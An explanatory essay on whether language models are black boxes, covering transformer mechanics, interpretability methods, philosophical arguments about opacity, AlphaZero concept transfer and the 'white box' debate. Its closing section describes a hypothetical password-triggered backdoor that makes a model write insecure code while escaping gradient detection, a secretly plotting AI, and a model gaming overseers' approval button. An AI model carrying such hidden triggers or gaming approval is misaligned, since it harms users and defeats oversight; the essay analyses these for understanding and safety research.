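# Whether Language Models Are Black Boxes, and What Would Count as Explaining Them

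## What "black box" means when said of a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. The program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by an automatic procedure called training. Large models have billions of weights.

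People often call language models black boxes. Strictly, a black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. More loosely, it is any system whose workings nobody understands. Most people who apply the phrase to language models seem to mean the looser sense, since anyone who has a model's weights can print out every number. Some philosophers think large networks are opaque by nature. Others think people who use the label confuse a lack of understanding with a lack of access. Much of this disagreement depends on which sense of the phrase a speaker has in mind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what trained networks do by the causal workings of their parts.

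### From sealed boxes to neural networks

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gave the classic statement of the problem. An engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, where he may apply any voltage or shock he likes, and output terminals, which he can observe. He has to work out what he can about the contents. Ashby mentions one real case, a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective. Somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

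The engineer has only a record of inputs and outputs over time. In one of Ashby's examples, the box has two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. The engineer sorts the record and finds that with the input at α, f always leads to f, g to j, h to j, and j to f. A similar row for β completes the table except for g, because the record has no case of g under β. The table predicts what the box will do next but doesn't show how it is wired. Ashby concluded that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, everything an observer can learn about the box comes from re-coding the record.

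Knowing how a system behaves also doesn't tell us which mechanism produces the behaviour. Suppose a circuit conducts only when two relays are both energised. Two contacts in series would behave this way, but so would indefinitely many other networks, as the mathematician Claude Shannon showed.

A black box is defined for a given choice of inputs and outputs, so an experimenter who takes more variables into account has, in Ashby's terms, a new box. For example, attaching a meter to a wire inside the casing adds an output from which the experimenter can learn more. An engineer might also ignore the inside of a device on purpose. A 1949 article in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, quoted in the Wordorigins entry *black box*, proposed to "regard the transistor as a black box" and simply measure its terminals, because circuit design did not require the physics.

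By the 1990s critics were applying the phrase to neural networks, programs that chain together many simple arithmetic units and whose weights come from training. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that networks appear as black boxes because nobody can explain their decisions, then devoted much of the survey to researchers who had examined their internals. David Rumelhart and colleagues had trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, and examined its weights. One internal unit encoded nationality, since two people in the same place in the two trees had opposite weights leading into it. Another unit encoded the generation. Baron complained that every such interpretation depended on the particular problem and that there was no general method. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks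 black boxes?*, still counted the label among the major criticisms of neural networks, and offered an interpretation meant to make it no longer apply. For these writers, the phrase had come to mean that a network lacked a satisfactory explanation, even though its weights were available.

### How text becomes a prediction

Modern language models use a design called the transformer. They first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the fragments need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

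Each token number then picks out a list of numbers, called an embedding, from a table that is itself part of the weights. This list starts off the residual stream at that position in the text: a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this picture at the AI company Anthropic. If x is the stream at one position, a layer does roughly this, leaving out some rescaling:

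x becomes x + attention(x and earlier positions), and then x becomes x + feedforward(x)

*The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains that each attention head and each neuron literally adds its own term to the stream, so the final list of numbers is the original embedding plus a very long sum of these terms.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each earlier position a weight, and brings over a weighted average of their contents. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the list of features for "bat" may begin with both sport and animal features, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier.

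The feed-forward part of a layer (often called the MLP) works on one position at a time and is made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function. In typical designs, this function lets large positive totals through and keeps negative ones near zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second fixed list of weights by that activation and adds the product to the stream. More generally, an activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular text.

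After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the stream into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j))

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

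Weights are easy to confuse with activations, but only the activations change with the text the model processes.

### Who can read what

The Conversation's *What is a black box?* explains the term from the point of view of a user, who can give the system input and receive output but cannot examine the code or logic in between. For someone who uses a language model through a chat service, the model is close to Ashby's sealed box.

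Someone who holds the weights, by contrast, can read every weight and record every activation on any text. The holder may be the developer or, if the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama-3-8B, anyone with a good enough computer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this access to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron, then adds, "But all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

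There are two standard ways to learn more from the numbers. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information. For example, a probe by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann review, used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The test statements were unambiguous, and the researchers processed the activations somewhat before classifying them. Keller and Eisenmann infer that the model is determining whether a statement is true by the time it reaches its middle layers. The probe alone supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain enough information for a classifier to separate true statements from false ones. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

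Researchers intervene on a model by changing an internal value and observing the effect. They can remove the value, which is called ablation, or replace it with one from another run, which is called patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher could copy in some activations from a run on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". If the answer changed to "Sacramento", those activations would be carrying the identity of the state, or something closely tied to it.

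Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off part of a model and found that other parts took over its function, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part was unused.

### Three claims under one label

Someone who calls a language model a black box might mean that we cannot look inside it, that we do not know what rule it follows, or that no person could grasp the rule even if somebody found it. People shift between these meanings, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

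The claim that we cannot look inside a language model is false for anyone who has its weights. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that deep networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection and a computer can handle all of them. The claim is true for users of a closed service, but only because the company has kept the weights private.

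Not knowing the rule is a separate problem, and publishing the weights does not solve it. Duede argues that the formula for a trained network is exact, yet nobody can, in general, say what its terms mean or how its parts contribute to the output. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete language model into 200 lines of Python code. The model learns to produce plausible first names one letter at a time, and it has 4,192 weights according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). A person doing one multiplication a second could work through its prediction of a single letter in about an hour. They would get the right probabilities, but probably without much idea of why the model gave "a" a higher probability than "e".

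A language model is a black box to particular people at particular times. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) quotes a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. On this definition, a model can be more opaque to its users than to its developers, and it can become less opaque over time. We may also know the rules behind only some of a model's behaviours.

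The claim that nobody could grasp the rule is much stronger, and people usually believe it because the models are so large. The hand calculation that takes an hour for Karpathy's model would take more than two centuries for one token in Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we imagined it slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long enough program would take longer than a human life, so the program stays opaque in practice.

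A person can know what a computation does without stepping through it. In the 1970s the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours suffice for any map. The program ran for over a month on 1,834 cases, and no human can check the resulting proof by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) nevertheless counts the program as transparent, because its makers could say at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing with it. So length alone does not put a rule beyond human understanding. A rule would be beyond understanding if no statement of it were both short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to be useful.

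Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that we will never have a complete interpretation of a neural network. Drawing on the philosophy of language, Demichelis says that people cannot fully state the rules they follow in using words such as "wolf", and that networks that learn from examples are in the same position, so only partial interpretations are possible. One example in the paper is the value 0.42 at neuron 456, which means nothing to anyone. This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because Bürger's probe separated true statements from false ones by combining many activations, without interpreting any of them individually. Philosophers who write about essential opacity make a more careful argument about the limits of human knowers in general.

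### A written procedure and an unwritten model

"How does it work?" can be a question about training or about the model that training produces, and the answers are very different.

Karpathy's 200 lines of code contain the whole training procedure: the data, the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the loops for training and running the model. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. The program starts with random weights. It takes a name from a list of 32,000, predicts each letter from the ones before it, calculates which direction to move each weight to make the correct letter more probable, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction.

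After training on 1,000 names, the model's loss has fallen from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct symbol. The model chooses among 27 symbols, and the natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3, so it began by guessing at random. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to an even choice among roughly eleven symbols. The model has evidently learned something about how names are spelled, but no line of the file states which letters tend to follow which. Whatever it learned is in the 4,192 numbers, which no person chose.

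Duede and Davey also locate the opacity in the trained network. They see nothing mysterious about the central training algorithm, which students in a first machine learning class often have to write themselves. Creel likewise separates the algorithm that guides the learning from the one that the system learns. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared training a model to gardening in Quanta Magazine: you plant the seed, water it and weed around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" So someone who insists that we know exactly how language models work, because it is all matrix multiplication and next-word prediction, doesn't necessarily contradict someone who says that nobody knows how they work. The first may be talking about the training procedure and the arithmetic, and the second about what the trained weights do.

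Duede goes further, claiming that we cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. That does not seem to follow. Nobody wrote the weights of the family-tree network either, yet Rumelhart's group could identify nationality and generation in them. Training explains why a model comes without a description of its algorithm. Whether someone could write that description afterwards depends on the finished model, and success with a small network does not show whether it is possible for a large one.

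### Creel's three levels on one prompt

Creel proposes dividing transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency, which Duede and Davey call algorithmic, is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that a person can have any one without the others.

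Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, handles a prompt that asks for the capital of the state Dallas is in. The right answer is "Austin".

At the functional level, we want to know what rule the model uses to reach "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or training might have given it a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" that doesn't involve Texas. Both would produce the same output, so, as with the relay circuit, we cannot tell them apart from behaviour on this prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues therefore looked inside the model using an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt (properties the model represents internally) feed into one another and into the output. Keller and Eisenmann report that the graph contained the two-step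 route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

Someone could know that much and still lack structural transparency. They might not know which attention heads and neurons get the model from Dallas to Texas, or whether the same ones get it from Oakland to California. A complete list of the weights contains the answers in some sense, but Creel doubts that a map of the parts helps much when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as the units of a deep network.

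The run level concerns what happened on one particular occasion. It includes the exact tokens, among them any text that a chat service placed before the user's question, as well as the activations, the random draw that selected the answer, and the machine that did the arithmetic. In Creel's hardware example, cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope. A language model can also go wrong because of the random draw. If it gave "Austin" a probability of 95% and the program sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, about one user in twenty would get a different answer, and nobody would find a fault in the weights. Someone who has the weights and logs everything can know almost everything about a run and still not know what rule the model was following.

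The Dallas result also covers less than it might appear to. Creel objects to accounts on which tracing one input to one output would make a whole system transparent, because some paths through a program may be easy to follow while the rest are practically impossible to follow. An attribution graph for one prompt traces one such path. Keller and Eisenmann note that the method works only for some types of prompt, since people cannot interpret all the features. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models using different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that feel arbitrary. Someone who reworded the question about Dallas might therefore have to trace the model's computation again.

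## The case that large models are opaque by nature

Some philosophers think that large models will stay opaque however long people study them. The idea is older than language models. Paul Humphreys developed it for computer simulations, in which a machine works through a system's equations in far more steps than anyone could by hand.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) distinguished this permanent opacity from the ordinary kind, which ends when somebody learns more. Humphreys calls a process essentially epistemically opaque to an agent X exactly when X, because of X's nature, cannot know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, they are the steps that justify the theorem, and a step that one reader needs may be too trivial for another to count.

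Under this definition, "opaque by nature" describes a relation between a model and a certain kind of mind. A calculation that is essentially opaque to a human being might be transparent to something with a better memory and a longer life. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the definition to whoever has to make a decision, so that a process is opaque if that person could not survey its steps in time. For example, the process behind a diagnosis would be opaque to a doctor who could check it only after the patient had died. According to an earlier post on the blog, our own brains are similarly opaque to us, since we cannot inspect many of their processes even when we know the inputs and outputs.

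### Too many steps to survey

Humphreys calls simulations essentially opaque mainly because they have too many steps. No human "can examine and justify every element" of such a computation, and Humphreys doubts that a group could reproduce or understand one either. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, quote the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, who make a version of this claim about deep networks, that people cannot follow, in any reasonable time, the computations that train a network or those that turn a particular input into an output. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since calculating one token from Llama-3-8B by hand would take two centuries.

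Whether a simulation is opaque in this sense depends on which of its steps are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it does not come out as opaque whether we divide it into large steps or small ones. If we divide it into a few large steps, such as the solution of the equations at each point in time, the steps seem relevant, but a scientist can know them because they show up in the output. If we divide it into a huge number of tiny steps, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to.

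The philosophers Durán and Formanek ask whether a person could check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided up. Large models clearly fail this test, but so does the sum of a billion whole numbers, and most people would say they understand what a computer is doing when it adds up a long column. Karpathy's tiny model of first names passes the test, but someone who checked it by hand would probably still not know why it gave one letter a higher probability than another. So the test measures how long checking takes, which is only loosely related to understanding. Beisbart instead proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, size is one of several sources of difficulty.

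Humphreys's own examples suggest that a system too large to survey can still have a useful short account. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and a reader would still have to recognise temperature or turbulence in it. Humphreys uses the example to show that people have to bring in higher-level descriptions. People have done so for water, and anyone can use a thermometer without surveying the molecules. Humphreys also grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact formulas for the equations that now need simulation. Some of the opacity that looks essential may therefore come from the limits of current mathematics.

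None of this guarantees that a language model has anything like a temperature. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to think it might not. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it. The essay argues that the behaviour of a very capable AI agent in its environment will plausibly turn out to be irreducible, so that the best way to predict it is to run the agent in exactly that environment. Such an agent would be too large to survey, and its behaviour would also have no short account. However, the essay offers irreducibility as a plausible guess, and it allows that coarser models of the agent might make robust predictions of a limited kind.

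### A human with a machine's help

Essential opacity is relative to a knower, so it matters whether the knower is a person alone or a person with a computer. The same question came up over the four-colour theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko said that no mathematician could survey the proof. According to Beisbart, Paul Teller replied that the mathematicians who produced it did survey all the cases, using a computer.

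Teller's reply is less satisfying if the assistant is itself a large AI system, because a person who asks one opaque model to explain another seems to get an answer without gaining understanding. But a person can check an explanation without knowing how the assistant found it. If the assistant reports that certain activations carry the identity of the state in the question about Dallas, a person can test this by patching in activations from the Oakland prompt.

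Doboszewski and Elder similarly argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque imaging method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods give independent checks on the results. People should likewise be able to establish that an opaque assistant is reliable if they can test its explanations. Some of what is opaque to an unaided person would then not be opaque to a person with such an assistant. But the assistant could find a short account of a model only if one existed, and there is an argument that none exists for the best models.

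### What a summary leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the argument by comparing file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that did the same thing, and the large one would have been unnecessary. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem ages ago.

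Those who think large models are opaque by nature also argue that compressing a model into a summary loses the unusual cases first. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule gets right. A summary of the model's main features leaves out these situations, which are often the dangerous ones.

The argument from file size seems right about explanations that would let a reader reproduce everything the model does. Such an explanation would amount to a copy of the model, and a good language model probably can't be copied in a paragraph. But an explanation can do much less and still be useful. A person can explain how to look up a word in a dictionary without reciting the entries. Presumably much of a language model's size comes from storing particular facts, such as state capitals, and an explanation of how the model retrieves a capital doesn't have to list them all. A useful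 explanation can also be much longer than a paragraph and still much shorter than a terabyte, just as the explanations in cell biology are useful even though they fill libraries and no biologist holds them all in mind at once.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Someone who knows that a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin still can't predict what it will do with Texarkana, which straddles Texas and Arkansas. People can add exceptions to an account once they find them, but a short account that works on ordinary text doesn't show where it will fail.

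Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying models from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than giving up on understanding them. In their AI Frontiers article, they compare models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing each molecule. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after someone removes entire layers, and they take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts tells us more than the parts do. They are arguing against trying to build a complete account from small parts, so a reader could accept everything they say about compression and still expect useful explanations at a higher level.

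### Concepts that match no human word

Even a short, accurate account would be useless to people who could not understand its terms. Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado extended the notion of opacity from processes to representations in 2017, and Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity". Ratti (2026) reconstructs the argument in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. People choose a network's architecture, but the network develops its internal representations during training, and nothing requires these to be built from human concepts. The representations are also implicit and distributed, so someone has to transform the raw numbers or draw inferences from them to find out what the representations refer to, and this may not yield anything a person can interpret.

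In older methods of analyzing brain scans, for example, a psychiatrist chooses measurements already used in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex, and gives them to the program. A deep network can make its own measurements by passing a filter over the image and computing weighted sums of the pixels. These measurements may predict a diagnosis well without corresponding to anything in a psychiatry textbook. Ratti rejects Humphreys's conclusion that machine learning removes scientists from the process, because they still control other parts of the work. But a scientist could keep that control and still not know what the network's measurements mean.

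Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, supports part of the argument. In an ordinary linear regression, nearly every variable stands for something, such as a person's height in centimetres. Duede finds no good reason to believe that the units and weights in a deep network stand for individual aspects of the world in this way. He acknowledges that opacity prevents him from checking this directly, so his argument does not rule out that some do. A combination of units could also represent a concept, as it would under superposition, the hypothesis that networks store features in overlapping directions.

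Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, since physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a milder version of the problem that already exists. AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often struggle to understand the patterns it finds. He adds that interpretability research has begun to help.

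AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a good test of whether networks left to themselves form alien concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probes to recover many human chess concepts from its activations. This suggests that the structure of a problem can lead a machine and a person to some of the same ideas. Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect them to share even more of our concepts.

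The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* notes that the probes tended to reconstruct the human concepts incompletely. The study also looked only for concepts that people already had, so it could provide little evidence about any they lacked.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the missing ones. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations, i.e. a list of numbers v. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with the activations z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a non-zero v that solved

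minimise the sum of |v(i)|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Keeping the sum of absolute values small pushes most entries of v to zero, which makes the concept simpler. With the resulting v, the preferred plan scores at least as high as the worse plan at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

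This gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. They first checked whether a machine could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

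Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

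| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry is probably a misprint for 7 of 16, which fits the paper's reported gain of 6 percentage points. With that correction, the group's score rose from 25% to 46% correct. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

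In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3, while AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5. If Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king. White can then sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and the novelty seems to lie in how AlphaZero combines them. The grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying this concept and 2 of 4 afterward.

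The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is fairly weak. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that the grandmasters may just have become more willing to look for strange moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to rule this out, but only the machine students had such a comparison. The paper also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes chance a much more plausible explanation for the gain.

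If the effect is real, people can learn at least some concepts they have no word for, so the lack of a word is not enough to make a concept essentially opaque. But the concepts in the study had passed a strict filter for teachability, so the result is little evidence about the rest of what AlphaZero knows. It is also unclear how well the four grandmasters understood what they had learned. They may have acquired a feel for AlphaZero's moves without being able to say what makes them good, in which case they learned some of what it knows without anybody having explained it. Newsroom America adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

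### Opacity in how a model learns

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that the learning process is opaque even to designers with full access to it. They treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather or an animal population. The weights are the system's state, the training algorithm is the rule that updates that state, and the training data are the system's environment.

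In many such systems a small difference at the start grows into a large one. Stein and Raidl's example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population in which x becomes 4x(1 − x) at every step. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. In neural networks the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution from which the programmer draws them. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a network could learn an image task from one starting distribution and fail to converge from another that differed in one parameter.

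Feedback makes training harder still to analyse. The basic update for a single weight is

new w(i) = old w(i) − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to w(i))

where ε is a small step size. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, so each update affects the later updates of the rest. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a workable theory of how the weights of a realistic network move. Researchers fall back on experiments, some of which other researchers have failed to reproduce.

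The outcome also depends on context, meaning the training data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Since removing any of these properties would change how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible".

Stein and Raidl make a good case that even experts often can't tell in advance how a training run will turn out. The experiments they rely on involve supervised networks, mostly for classifying images, but language models are probably no easier to predict. Unpredictable learning may still be possible to understand, though. The logistic map is a one-line equation that a schoolchild can follow, yet nobody can forecast it far ahead from a rough starting value. Researchers who study training also have the exact starting values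 and can repeat the run, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge.

Stein and Raidl also suggest that reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless people build interpretable systems from the outset. This goes well beyond what they have shown about training, since a finished model could be readable even if its learning was opaque. Their comparison with nature also gives some reason for hope, because ecologists have equations for how predator and prey populations rise and fall together, even though they can't predict what will happen to each animal. Stein and Raidl think that a similar search for the right level of description might help with neural networks.

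### Whether networks should be easier than biology

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to all of these arguments by comparing neural networks with living things. Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not daunted by the harder task. Potts allows that current approaches to explanation might fail, but takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

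The main advantage of studying a network is that researchers can record every activation, run the same input again and change one value while everything else stays the same, which no biologist can do with a living animal. Determinism doesn't help much by itself, since the logistic map is also deterministic and its long-run behavior can still be hard to predict. People built the networks, but that helps less than it seems to, since nobody wrote the weights.

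Biologists have explained a great deal without a complete account of any organism, and without first showing that such an account was possible. This is a good reason to try to explain parts of what a model does. It doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases. Biologists have the same worry, because a drug whose mechanism they understand can still harm a few patients for unforeseen reasons. A network is a closed system only when researchers study it on its own. Once it is browsing the web or talking to users, its behaviour also depends on the inputs it receives there, and researchers can't hold all of them fixed.

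## The case that the label confuses access with understanding

Philosophers of essential opacity accept the phrase "black box" and ask whether anyone could ever open the box. Other people think the phrase is wrong. Some say a system isn't a black box if its owner can read and rewrite every part of it. Others, mostly critics of the technology industry, say the phrase makes companies' decisions look like mysteries of nature.

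### The white box argument

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that neural networks are white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the argument in *AI is easy to control* to support their claim that developers have far better tools for shaping an AI system than parents have for shaping a child.

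Brains are black boxes on this view, because we can't observe most of what happens inside them. Brain scans pick up only coarse traces such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they wanted. A developer can calculate how to change every weight in a network to get more of some behaviour.

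The method for doing this, backpropagation, produces a gradient, which is a list containing one slope for each weight. If g(i) is the slope for weight i, and someone changes each weight by a small amount d(i), then

change in score ≈ sum over all weights i of g(i) × d(i)

The score can be anything the developer chooses to measure. If a model had two weights with slopes of 4 and −1, raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.05. Someone who could only change the weights and watch the output would have to measure the slopes one at a time, which would take eight billion trials for Llama-3-8B. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass.

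A commenter on Belrose's essay imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, the form of a program that a machine runs, which usually lacks the programmer's notes. The engineer could look at every bit and step through the program as it ran, but the resulting trace, though complete and accurate, would explain almost nothing. The commenter predicted that most engineers would still call the file closer to a black box than a white one.

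Belrose answered that compiled code is a white box in a minimal sense but lacks gradients. Changing what the code does would take a lot of analysis, whereas anyone with a trillion network weights can train them further on a new task. The commenter objected that being easy to change is different from being easy to understand. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust but is still a black box. A simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but you can learn how it works in thirty seconds.

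The two sides meant different things by "white box". Belrose and Pope use it for a system that an optimiser can change from the inside, and Pope has said this holds even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. The commenter uses it for a system that somebody can explain. Belrose knew the new label might confuse people, but thought "black box" was also a confusing and bad framing, and wanted to replace it.

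Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", and offered two statements that both sides could accept. The first is that people can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple", it might take decades to give a satisfying account of why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched left in thin air could explain the fault much sooner.

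Belrose is right about black boxes in Ashby's strict sense, but read-write access doesn't refute the looser claim that nobody understands the models. Belrose's essay also claimed that we can analyse networks however we want "at essentially no cost", which is true of computing a gradient but not of finding out what the weights do. Byrnes may have been too pessimistic. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, expected a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade. Within two years, Anthropic had traced how one of its models works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, though its method explained the model's behaviour only on particular prompts.

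### What gradients miss

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to a model's weights on the examples used to compute it. Suppose one neuron stays at zero unless the text contains a certain password, in which case it makes the model write insecure code. On text without the password, changing the neuron's output weights makes no difference, so their gradients are exactly zero. A developer could compute gradients on a million ordinary texts and find no sign of the problem, even with full access to the weights that cause it.

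This is a problem for Belrose's boldest claim, that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. Belrose wrote that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would notice and almost surely make the plan less likely, because it favours the simplest solution that performs well and a secret plot doesn't improve performance. Byrnes replied that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Belrose saw no reason to expect the brain's reward system to remove every such desire. The password neuron suggests that a weight can be included in the calculation and still escape correction, so the claim depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions, which access to the weights doesn't settle.

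Gradients are also only as useful as the score they are computed from. Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's post, agreed that white box access is a real advantage that we don't have with humans, but worried about training models to produce answers that merely look good to the people judging them. Suppose that during training, a model's overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy and only then. A model with the goal of making people happy would get the same score as one with the goal of getting the button pressed, so neither the score nor its gradient could be used to tell them apart.

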